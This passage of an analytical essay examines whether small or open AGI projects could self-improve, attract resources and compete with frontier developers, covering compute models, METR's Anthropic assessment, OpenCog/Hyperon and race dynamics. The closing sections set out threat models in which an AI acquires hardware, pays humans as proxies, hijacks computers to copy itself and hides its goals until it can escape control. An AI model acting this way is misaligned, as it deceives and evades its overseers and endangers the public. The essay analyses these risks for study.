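L is research labour, from people or AI, and C is now the compute for experiments. The number a sets the relative importance of labour, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Enough labour can make up for a lack of compute if ρ is above zero, but if ρ is below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve.

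When ρ is negative, the term aL^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour increases, so even unlimited labour can't raise R above (1−a)^(1/ρ)·C. If a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, this limit is 2C. A project that starts with one unit of each input has R = 1. If C stays fixed, ten times the labour raises R to 1.8, and a million times raises it to just under 2.

A negative ρ can still leave a lot of room for growth if it is close to zero. The table shows how much a project gains by adding labour while keeping its experimental compute fixed, with a = 0.5.

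| ρ | R with 1,000 times the labour | Limit of R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times the original | 2 times |
| −0.25 | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 266 times | No limit |

The sign of ρ largely determines how far a small project can go alone. If ρ is negative, the system's own labour eventually stops adding to R. The growth equation then becomes g = θ·R^λ·A^(−β) with R fixed, so progress slows whenever β is positive, even if λ is greater than β. The project can speed up again only by getting more compute from outside. If ρ is positive, better software keeps adding useful labour, and the project can keep accelerating slowly with the chips it has.

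When ρ is zero, the condition for acceleration becomes a·λ > β. If a and λ are both 0.5, β would have to be below 0.25, half the limit in the first version of the model.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, based on the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If replacing one with the other is easy, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher.

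They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, labour and compute can replace each other well enough to avoid a hard limit. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, with a = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research input about 330-fold.

Their second version counts how many experiments close to the size of its largest model a company could run with its research compute. Each such experiment takes more compute as models grow. This version gives an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

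The two versions give opposite answers from the same data, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate.

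The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated that price differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, though they say they got qualitatively similar results in every check. An elasticity of 0.89 would still let unlimited labour raise research input about 300-fold, so the limit might not matter for a long time.

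The second version isn't necessarily worse for a small project. It counts experiments relative to the size of the model, and a team with a small model can run full-size tests with little compute. If a small project and a large developer each use half of their compute for experiments, they could run the same number, each at its own scale. The small project's discoveries may be less useful, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a team that tests only small models might discard an innovation as important as the Transformer.

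AI agents can make some improvements with very few experiments. For instance, they can rewrite the code that runs on the chips and immediately measure whether it is faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help most with this kind of work, but notes that the gains can run out quickly. If code uses a chip at 50% of its peak efficiency, perfect code is only twice as fast. If two processes each use half of a system's computing power, making one a thousand times more efficient cuts the total by just under half. Self-improvement can therefore start quickly and then stall.

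The paper also estimates whether self-improvement at frontier developers is strong enough to sustain itself. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and finds that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point, less than the 15% needed. The real gain is probably even smaller, because the fourfold figure is probably too high.

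On these numbers, AI wasn't yet improving itself enough in September 2026 for the acceleration to continue without more people or chips. But the average covers a period when early models hardly helped, and the latest models probably add more per point.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about what is happening now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its researchers examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, the comparison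 period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the idea that experiments already impose a hard limit, but only for a company with enormous compute.

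Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Well-specified tasks are also easier to train for and measure than most real work, so the pace of improvement on less clearly defined work may not have doubled.

Outsiders may be able to check more in future. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how developers allocate their compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

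Doubling the pace of progress probably takes much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that because Anthropic's progress also comes from training larger models, a doubled pace means its methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better methods, labour must have risen four to nine times, the square of that increase. Ideas also get harder to find as the company uses up the easy ones. She guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive, and notes that some Anthropic employees put the figure at about twelve.

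The twelvefold figure doesn't clearly meet the 15% condition. If the gain were spread over more than 18 index points, it would average less than 15% a point, and Claude had already gained 16 points by Opus 4.8. The figure also measures people's productivity, while the condition applies to research as a whole, including experiments.

Tadepalli disagrees with METR about what caused the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After accounting for this, he estimates that AI itself contributed less than half of the acceleration. His argument is consistent with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute can't explain the acceleration, because it concerns compute for experiments.

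One of his calculations uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour ten times as productive, progress becomes 3.5 times as fast with the same experimental compute, or ten times as fast with ten times the compute. A small project might buy AI agents as good as Anthropic's public ones, but it would get only the smaller gain without more chips to test the agents' ideas.

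### Do the gains stay with those who have the most compute?

Leading companies may be able to run far more AI researchers than small projects can. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, as saying that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The estimate is loose, but with λ = 0.5, a 10,000-fold gap in compute would make a small project's self-improvement 100 times slower than a leading company's.

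Better AI also brings in money for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this as a separate source of acceleration, in which a company sells its AI, uses the proceeds to buy more compute and trains a better model. The compute of a small project that sells nothing stays the same while the leader's keeps growing.

Many of the gains spread beyond the company because it sells access to its models, its employees move to other companies, and competitors copy what works. In the table of growth rates, a small project working alone takes over twenty years to double the quality of its software. If it did no research and adopted other people's improvements four months late, its software quality would double every eight months, like the large developer's. For most small projects, what other people release therefore matters much more than what their own systems discover.

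A small project that follows the leaders may still fall further behind them. If open models stay four months behind while progress doubles in speed, the gap in ability equals eight months of progress at the old speed. The delay could also grow if companies keep their strongest research models private for longer.

A small project could escape this pattern if its AI labour could replace experiments, it kept finding improvements that nobody else had, and its software was efficient enough to make up for having few chips. The evidence that all three would hold together is weak. If experiments limit progress, the project needs more compute, and its system's intelligence would help mainly by attracting people and money or by gaining resources outside the project.

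## How small and open projects gain people, money and computing power

A small project that runs short of researchers or chips can try to attract more. Supporters of open AGI, meaning AGI with code and designs that anyone can inspect and use, expect a working demonstration to bring in volunteer programmers and users. These volunteers and users would find faults, add features and sometimes lend hardware or money, which would improve the demonstration and attract more volunteers.

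The speed of this growth loop depends on k, the number of newcomers each contributor's work attracts before that contributor leaves. If contributors stay for T years on average, the number of contributors changes by a factor of e^((k−1)t/T) after t years, so the project shrinks if k is below 1. If people stay for two years and k is 1.5, growing from 10 contributors to 10,000 takes almost 28 years. If k is 3, it takes about 7 years. To grow that much in one year, each contributor would have to attract about 15 others.

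A dramatic event can temporarily raise k that far. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in early 2020, when it began studying the virus that causes COVID-19. Much of that computing power was gone within a couple of years.

### Goertzel and Pitt's case for open AGI

Ben Goertzel has spent longer than almost anyone trying to start such a loop for AGI. He co-founded OpenCog in 2008 and now leads SingularityNET, a company that develops its successor, Hyperon. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that nobody could guarantee an AGI would treat people well, but developers could improve the odds. They expected AGI research to attract more resources once it showed more exciting practical abilities, and they expected some of those resources to support work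 on ethics.

They called the turning point an "AGI Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on space research. They defined it as an achievement that makes it obvious to the public and policy makers that useful, human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term.

Goertzel and Pitt used the idea of a Sputnik moment mainly to argue against bans. They argued that governments would struggle beforehand to separate AGI research from ordinary useful software, and that countries that continued with AGI afterwards would gain an advantage over those that stopped. They made an exception for a false alarm, in which progress stalls after the exciting result and leaves time to negotiate treaties.

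The idea of an AGI Sputnik moment doesn't explain why the new resources would go to small or open projects. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is probably the closest thing to such a moment so far, and most of the money that followed went to large companies.

Goertzel and Pitt's safety argument for openness relies on Linus's law, a programming maxim: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A closed group gets less criticism of its code, and outside theorists can't look for flaws in its design. Secrecy doesn't reliably keep AGI out of the wrong hands either, because someone could corrupt the group's leaders, take its work by force or persuade a member to defect. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that malicious groups could also use open code, and said their preference for openness was an intuition they couldn't prove.

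Linus's law holds only if enough skilled people read the code. OpenSSL, which much of the internet used for encryption, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. The code was public, but the project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Reading code also reveals little about a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret fully.

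The last of their nine proposals is to build AGI sooner rather than later. The same design takes longer to develop on slow computers, so people have time to study each version and revise their ideas about ethics. If everyone waits, a careless group could later run the same design on much better hardware. With the price of computing halving every 30 months, a fixed budget bought almost 50 times as much in 2026 as in 2012. A system that took a year to learn something on the 2012 hardware would take about a week on the 2026 hardware.

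Goertzel and Pitt's proposal conflicts with the growth loop, because slow hardware holds a project back only if the project can't buy more. If an early prototype impressed the public, the project would get money for chips just when they wanted progress to be slow. The proposal is also much weaker now than it was in 2012, because anyone who finds a workable design can immediately run it on a great deal of hardware.

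### Hibbard's case for openness and regulation

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a separate case for openness in 2008, at the first conference on AGI. His paper *Open Source AI* treats openness as part of a system of government control. Hibbard argues that anyone who designs or pays for superhuman AI makes decisions for all humanity, much as elected officials do for voters. He says that people in that position are tempted to serve themselves, and that the usual remedy is to make their decisions public. He therefore wanted the law to treat AI designers as humanity's representatives, and so require them to publish their designs.

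Like Goertzel and Pitt, Hibbard thought a public design would let more people search for errors. He thought this was true even of a mathematical proof that an AI is safe, because published proofs often contain mistakes and a correct proof might not match the system that someone builds. He also hoped openness would reassure the public and make the political debate less hostile.

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that governments could control AGI, but Hibbard didn't see who else could enforce safety rules. He asked whether the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) intended to build an AI that took control of the world before governments could react and before "much better funded competitors" got there. Any small project that hopes to build AGI first and then protect everyone else has to answer the same question.

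Hibbard recognised that malicious or incompetent people could use an open design. His solution was for well-meaning people to build better AI first and use it to stop them. He expected democratic governments to win that race, because they control more technology than any other institution. So his case requires a government to take an open design and put more resources behind it than its rivals can, but it doesn't require a small project to outgrow anyone.

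He also expected governments to have plenty of time, because he thought human-level AI might need years or even decades of experience in the world before its intelligence grew explosively. This now looks optimistic, because a new copy of a trained model starts with everything the original has learned. So far, companies have also spent far more than governments on training frontier models.

Hibbard supported his view of open communities with his own experience. Starting in 1989, he had published the code of several programs for displaying scientific data in three dimensions, and he found that the people who joined in were generous and helpful. He acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. It is also a poor guide to AGI, since nobody could have seized much power by misusing his programs.

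### Goertzel's decentralised network

Goertzel argued in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026) that the safest route to AGI is to run Hyperon on a worldwide network with no central owner. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes Hyperon as a mostly new system based on ideas similar to OpenCog's. It combines neural networks with logical reasoning about uncertain facts, programs that evolve by trial and selection, and a shared store of knowledge called the Atomspace. The network's machines would be coordinated through ASI:Chain, a blockchain (a record that many computers maintain together).

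Goertzel says Hyperon doesn't need giant data centres. Its neural networks can use methods such as predictive coding, in which each part of the network learns mainly from its neighbours, so distant machines exchange less data. If he is right, rules that target large data centres wouldn't affect Hyperon.

Two of the seven conditions in Goertzel's argument concern growth. "Lead-scaling" is whether the whole network keeps improving faster than a group that breaks away with a copy, or fork. "Forkability" is whether the fork works well alone. An ordinary open-weight model is easy to fork because the download contains the whole model. Goertzel argues that a copy of his network's code would lack the shared knowledge, the other AI agents and the systems that help them cooperate. He expects every new participant to strengthen the whole network, so that forks fall further behind.

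The growth equation for self-improvement gives a rough estimate of this effect. If λ is 0.5, a fork with 1% of the network's resources improves its software a tenth as fast. But a company with 100 times the network's resources improves ten times as fast as the network, so lead-scaling favours whoever is largest, which is currently a frontier developer. A fork could also keep copying the improvements the network publishes, and would then lag only by the time copying takes.

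Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes a way to make forks much less useful. It protects the part of Hyperon that decides which of an enormous number of possible reasoning steps to take next. The system has to learn this skill from experience, and Goertzel expects the skill to be much better if that experience comes from many fields rather than one. The network would split what it had learned into secret shares and store them on many machines.

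Secret sharing can, for example, split the number 42 between three machines. The first two machines each receive a random number below 100, such as 17 and 90. The third receives 35, chosen so that the last two digits of the total, 142, give the original number. Any two shares reveal nothing about that number, but all three together recover it. The machines can also add two secret numbers by each adding its own shares, and more elaborate methods can carry out any calculation this way.

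In Goertzel's design, a group of machines would jointly calculate the next reasoning step without assembling the whole skill in one place, so no complete file would exist to steal. Because encryption slows computers down, most of the work would run without it. The goal is to prevent an attacker with a given budget and amount of time from extracting a system capable of causing a catastrophe, even if the full network is far above that level of capability.

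Goertzel admits that the protection has gaps. An attacker could watch the network's outputs for a long time and train an imitation, as Anthropic says three companies did with Claude. Someone could create many false identities to control enough machines, and a single carelessly kept log file could expose the secret. The network would also lack full protection until it had built up enough shared experience.

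A small project is especially vulnerable before its network is big enough to protect it. Rivals have the strongest reason to copy its system when it first does something impressive, which is likely to happen during this period. The project is supposed to grow by showing that result, but showing it would not be safe until the project was already large.

Goertzel's first essay lists broader weaknesses. He suggests that even if the main network stays far ahead, a system a tenth as capable might be enough to design a biological weapon. A government might rebuild much of the network's advantage outside it. People who own many of the network's tokens could also take control of its decisions, because voting power may depend partly on tokens. He says his team is working on this but doesn't yet have a proven solution.

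### OpenCog's and Hyperon's record since 2008

OpenCog began in January 2008, when Goertzel's company Novamente published a large part of its AI system, so the growth loop has had almost nineteen years to start.

OpenCog attracted 164 authors over the lifetime of its original code, according to Ecosyste.ms, a database of open-source software. In 2017, VentureBeat's *SingularityNET talks collaborative AI as its token sale hits 400% oversubscription* reported that more than 50 companies were using OpenCog.

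But the number of active contributors didn't keep growing. OpenCog says that most of its original code is obsolete as of 2021 and "very far" from AGI. The parts it has abandoned include earlier versions of the logic and program-evolution systems that Hyperon uses. OpenCog also says that its commercial projects "don't pay the bills".

OpenCog's Atomspace code is still being developed. Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 2,807 changes from three contributors in the year to January 2026, up from 667 changes by one contributor the year before. These figures exclude Hyperon, which has its own code and a larger team. Even so, during a major AI boom, Atomspace had far fewer contributors than Linus's law requires.

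The money came in December 2017, almost ten years after OpenCog began, when SingularityNET sold $36 million of digital tokens in under a minute. According to a press release published by FinSMEs (2017), buyers had wanted $361 million worth. In *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding" for his AGI plans. OpenCog had shown nothing close to AGI by then, so buyers were funding a promise, and they provided far more money than OpenCog had attracted by publishing code for ten years.

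That $36 million is almost eight times what OpenAI spent on compute to train GPT-3, though the comparison is rough because SingularityNET also had to use the money to build an online marketplace for AI services. According to Decrypt's *SingularityNET Puts $53 Million Toward an AI ‘Supercomputer’ and New Data Centers*, the company later committed another $53 million to hardware. At $3 per hour per H100, that would rent enough chips for about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 took. Lack of money therefore explains only part of OpenCog's slow progress.

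Tokens are also an unreliable source of funds. SingularityNET and several partners formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, with a common token. One partner later left, as The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports. Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* puts the token more than 90% below its peak and says the resulting lawsuits were unresolved in mid-2026. When enthusiasm fades, a project funded by tokens can lose money and contributors together, and each loss can lead to more.

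Hyperon reached its first alpha release, an early version for testing, in November 2025. IT Brief Australia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025) quotes Goertzel as saying that the Atomspace and the system's programming language had become extremely fast and scalable. This is useful engineering progress, but not evidence of general intelligence. ASI:Chain was released at the same time, as a development network, and was still one in the summer of 2026.

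In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel describes a plan from that summer to have AI agents do much of the work that human volunteers were supposed to do. Groups of agents would add one new mechanism to Hyperon at a time, test whether it helped, and keep or reject it. Dozens of groups could do this in parallel and share what they learned. Better agents would then write better code, and people would mostly answer questions when the agents got stuck.

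Goertzel calls this a "positive-feedback hypothesis" that nobody has yet demonstrated. While working through the plan, his team realised they didn't have the set of tests it depends on. Without those tests, neither they nor outsiders can say how close Hyperon is to AGI. He expected a "striking explosion in traction and capability" within three to twelve months, so we should know by the summer of 2027 whether he was right. A reader of his post expected slower progress, as people patiently find and correct the agents' blunders.

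The agents combine Hyperon's memory and reasoning with large language models, so in the short term the project depends partly on the kind of AI it is meant to replace. Goertzel wants to gradually shift control from the language model to Hyperon's own structures, but for now much of any improvement in the agents could come from a better language model.

Hyperon's design could still be right despite this record, since Hyperon could look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI. But a method that shows nothing useful until it is nearly complete can't attract many people or much hardware before then.

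### Training over ordinary internet connections

An open project with enough supporters could try to train a large model on their combined hardware. The main difficulty is communication between the machines. In ordinary training, each machine processes different text and calculates adjustments to the model's parameters, then all the machines average their adjustments before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters stored in four bytes each, every machine has to send about 40 gigabytes at each step. That takes almost an hour on a connection of 100 megabits per second, compared with seconds or less in a data centre.

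DiLoCo, a method that DeepMind published in 2023, lets each machine train alone for many steps before it exchanges data with the others. If the machines communicate once every 100 steps and compress each number from four bytes to one, they send 400 times less data.

The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 sites on three continents took part at once, communicating over the internet. Each site had a server with eight H100s, far more computing power than most volunteers have at home.

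Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was one of the largest runs of this kind up to then. It had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval and earn cryptocurrency, so the software had to check that each participant was contributing. On standard tests, the model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier, in 2023. The best open-weight models from large companies, by comparison, are only months behind the frontier.

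A project with about $1 million could rent the same amount of compute in a single data centre. So training over the internet helps mainly when people will lend hardware that they wouldn't pay for, or when a project doesn't want to depend on one cloud company.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | about 1,700 times smaller |
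| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 210 times smaller |
| A run ten times larger than Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | about 21 times smaller |

The largest frontier runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the real gaps are wider. Training compute rose eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or nearly fivefold a year. The largest frontier runs have been growing about as fast, so the ratio would stay roughly the same if both trends continued. But two runs are weak evidence for a trend, and training over the internet grew much faster from its very small start in 2020.

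About 116,000 gaming cards, each running continuously at 10¹⁴ operations per second, could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Folding@home shows that volunteers might provide that many devices. But its protein simulations split into pieces that computers can process separately, while the parts of a large model have to communicate constantly. A model the size of Covenant-72B also doesn't fit in the memory of one gaming card.

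Reinforcement learning suits a scattered network better, because each machine can attempt different tasks and send back short results. In 2025, Prime Intellect used this method to improve a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had published. This may be the most practical use of volunteers' hardware for now, but it starts with a model that a large company paid to train. Hyperon might need less communication than any of these systems if its methods work at scale, though nobody has yet shown a large model trained with them.

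### How private projects grow

Private projects can raise money by promising results, often long before they have any. Google reportedly paid over $500 million in 2014 for DeepMind, a start-up with a few dozen researchers and a program that learned to play Atari games.

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, donors pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, and Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. OpenAI's best-known language model at the time, GPT-2, had cost about $43,000 to train, so Microsoft was paying for what OpenAI might build with more compute. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and Microsoft reportedly invested another $10 billion in 2023.

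OpenAI went through the growth loop that open AGI supporters had hoped for, but it relied mostly on money where they had expected volunteers. It gave up much of its openness to grow this way. In OpenAI's early years, Goertzel had noted on his website that it had ample funds but hadn't committed to staying open in the long term.

More recent start-ups have raised large sums even faster. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. By July it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, without a product. Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop an alternative to language models. Safe Superintelligence, with $7 billion and no product, is the most extreme of the three.

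Thinking Machines' first $2 billion was more than 55 times what SingularityNET raised in its token sale. The founders' records probably explain the difference better than anything their new companies had shown. Murati, LeCun and Sutskever had helped to build important systems at large companies. Most of the small AGI projects in the 2020 survey had no one with a comparable record, so very few of them can raise money this way.

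Starting size hardly matters for a few projects, because a famous researcher with a plausible idea and a handful of staff can raise over a billion dollars within months. If Byrnes is right that a much cheaper design exists, such a researcher could test it at large scale long before proving to outsiders that it works.

### Rivals can copy what works

A project that wants to attract people or money usually has to show what it can do, which also shows its rivals what is worth copying. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. Open projects are even easier to copy. OpenCog's licence requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to publish the changes, but it covers only the code, so a company can implement the same ideas in its own software.

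Suppose an open project has $1 million of compute and a large rival has $1 billion. The project needs a method 1,000 times as efficient to match the rival. If the rival copies the method six months later, the rival is 1,000 times ahead again. To avoid falling behind again, the project would have to use those six months to grow extraordinarily fast or to gain something the rival couldn't copy.

Larger rivals can also hire away a small project's staff. Thinking Machines lost several of its co-founders to OpenAI and Meta within about a year of its launch.

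Copying isn't always quick. A company that has spent billions on language models may ignore a strange alternative for too long, and some advantages come from a community that a rival can't easily recreate. Linux, the open-source operating system, grew from one student's project in 1991 into software that runs most of the world's servers, partly because big companies joined in. Companies now pay most of the programmers who work on its core. An open AGI project that followed the same path would depend on some of the companies it set out to compete with.

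A project that gains people, money and computing power stops being small and becomes much easier to notice. Investment, token sales, job advertisements and large chip orders all leave traces. Safe Superintelligence says very little about its research, but journalists still reported its funding and approximate headcount.

A decentralised network would also be visible, since it has to advertise for participants, but it might have no owner whom a government could order to stop. Goertzel argues that nobody could enforce a pause on such a network. This may eventually be true of a system that runs well on scattered, ordinary hardware. But training runs over the internet have so far used servers full of expensive chips, and a government could put pressure on the people who own those servers or rent them out.

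## How dangerous a small project's system would be

If a small project built AGI, the harm would depend on how carefully the team built it, how much the system could do, and how well other people could respond. A reckless team might do little damage if its system ran on one server and many stronger systems existed. Even careful developers might cause a catastrophe if they published a system that somebody else misused.

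### Why competition makes teams less careful

Few of the small projects in Fitzgerald and colleagues' survey showed signs of safety work. The survey describes a race model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model is a simple game that shows how far competition can push even a team that cares about safety to skimp on it.

In the game, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

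Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The upper limit µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest possible team, when that team is fully cautious, by dropping all its own precautions. If µ is 4, dropping them closes only a quarter of the gap.

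Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, e is 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second-place team. Armstrong and colleagues calculate that the leader will choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. That is 0.4 here, so the chance of a disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.5 or more would allow the leader to take every precaution. Teams further back make no difference, however many there are. A small project therefore makes the leader less careful only if it becomes capable enough to take second place.

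The table averages the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, again with e at 0.5.

| Teams | µ | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 10 | 4 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

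When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. For example, with five teams, µ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. Adding teams never lowers the risk in this case or when everyone knows every team's capability.

More teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and µ is high. In the table, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in these two cases, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With ten teams, however, the competition is so strong that even fairly capable teams take risks, and the overall risk rises to 34%.

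In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this situation, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks, so they have a much better idea of who is ahead.

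If AGI requires enormous amounts of compute, differences in capability should affect who wins much more than a few skipped tests, and most small projects won't be near second place. If it requires one idea that takes little compute, many similar teams might be close to success at once, and a month of extra testing could make any of them lose. In the model, this second case has a low µ and a high n, the most dangerous combination in the table.

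The model also assumes that every team judges the danger correctly. A founder who thinks AGI disasters are impossible would take fewer precautions than the model predicts, with or without a race. And the game ends when somebody builds the first AI, so it doesn't cover the teams that build one later.

### How many copies a small project could run

Training compute affects how capable a system is, but the compute available afterwards determines how much work it can do. An AGI that runs as a single copy at human speed can do about as much as one person. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that AGIs could be dangerous without being much more intelligent than people, because they could copy themselves quickly and might coordinate better than people. The hardware they can use limits how many copies can run.

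Amazon's open model Ergo gives an idea of the costs, though it isn't AGI. It needs about 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token it produces. If chips reach 10% of their peak speed when generating text, a server with eight H100s can produce about 7,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 145 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. The server costs $210,000 a year to rent, or about $1,450 per copy. It would run fewer copies on long tasks, because each copy also needs memory to keep track of its work.

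A start-up that built an AGI of this size could therefore run the equivalent of a medium-sized company for the price of one or two engineers. A developer with a million of the same chips could run 18 million copies. If the two systems were equally capable, the start-up's would almost certainly lose a direct contest. But the equivalent of 145 skilled people working around the clock might be enough for a particular fraud or cyberattack.

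Projects that train a large model from scratch usually have the hardware to run many copies of it. A thousand H100s can do a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about a month, and could then run about 18,000 copies of a model like Ergo. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough to train and run an AGI, the project that builds it might own only a few cards. Its system would start with a few copies and would have to get more hardware to run more.

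### Earning, renting and copying

A system might look for more hardware even if nobody told it to. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that extra resources help with almost any goal, so an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could still have a reason to acquire them.

A small project's system could legally acquire more hardware by selling its work. At 2025 prices, a server with eight H100s costs about $250,000. If the copies running on each server earned $500,000 a year after expenses, the system could double its hardware every six months and go from eight chips to 10,000 in about five years. It would probably take longer if the system were based on a published model, because anyone else could run the same model and offer the same work for less. A system with abilities that nobody else could sell might charge far more and grow much faster.

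The system could expand within hours by renting chips. But cloud companies need to be paid and usually want to know who their customer is, so the system would need a person or company to act for it. It may not be hard to find one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI could pay people and companies to do tasks, including physical work that robots can't yet do. The paper also points out that the head of an organisation could work entirely remotely, so confining an AI to the internet restricts it less than one might think.

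The system could also break into other people's computers and copy itself there for free, though the owners may notice and switch the machines off. This works much better for small systems. Ergo is far too big for an ordinary computer, while a system that fits on one gaming graphics card could run on a very large number of home computers. A compact design would therefore be easy to spread as well as cheap to train. Hijacked computers with slow connections would be more useful for running separate copies than for training a larger model.

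A system that is still weak has a reason to behave well. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI bent on preserving itself would hide its goals and cooperate with people for mutual benefit only until it could win a conflict. A team of three would have to notice this deception while also building the system, selling it and raising money.

### How much compute harmful uses need

Bengio and colleagues expect the risk from AI agents to rise with compute, because more compute makes an AI more capable. An AI needs strong abilities in areas such as hacking and deception to escape human control, so escape becomes more likely as compute increases. More compute could also let an escaped AI do more damage, for example by designing biological weapons or controlling robots. On this view, a small project is less dangerous than a frontier developer because it has less compute.

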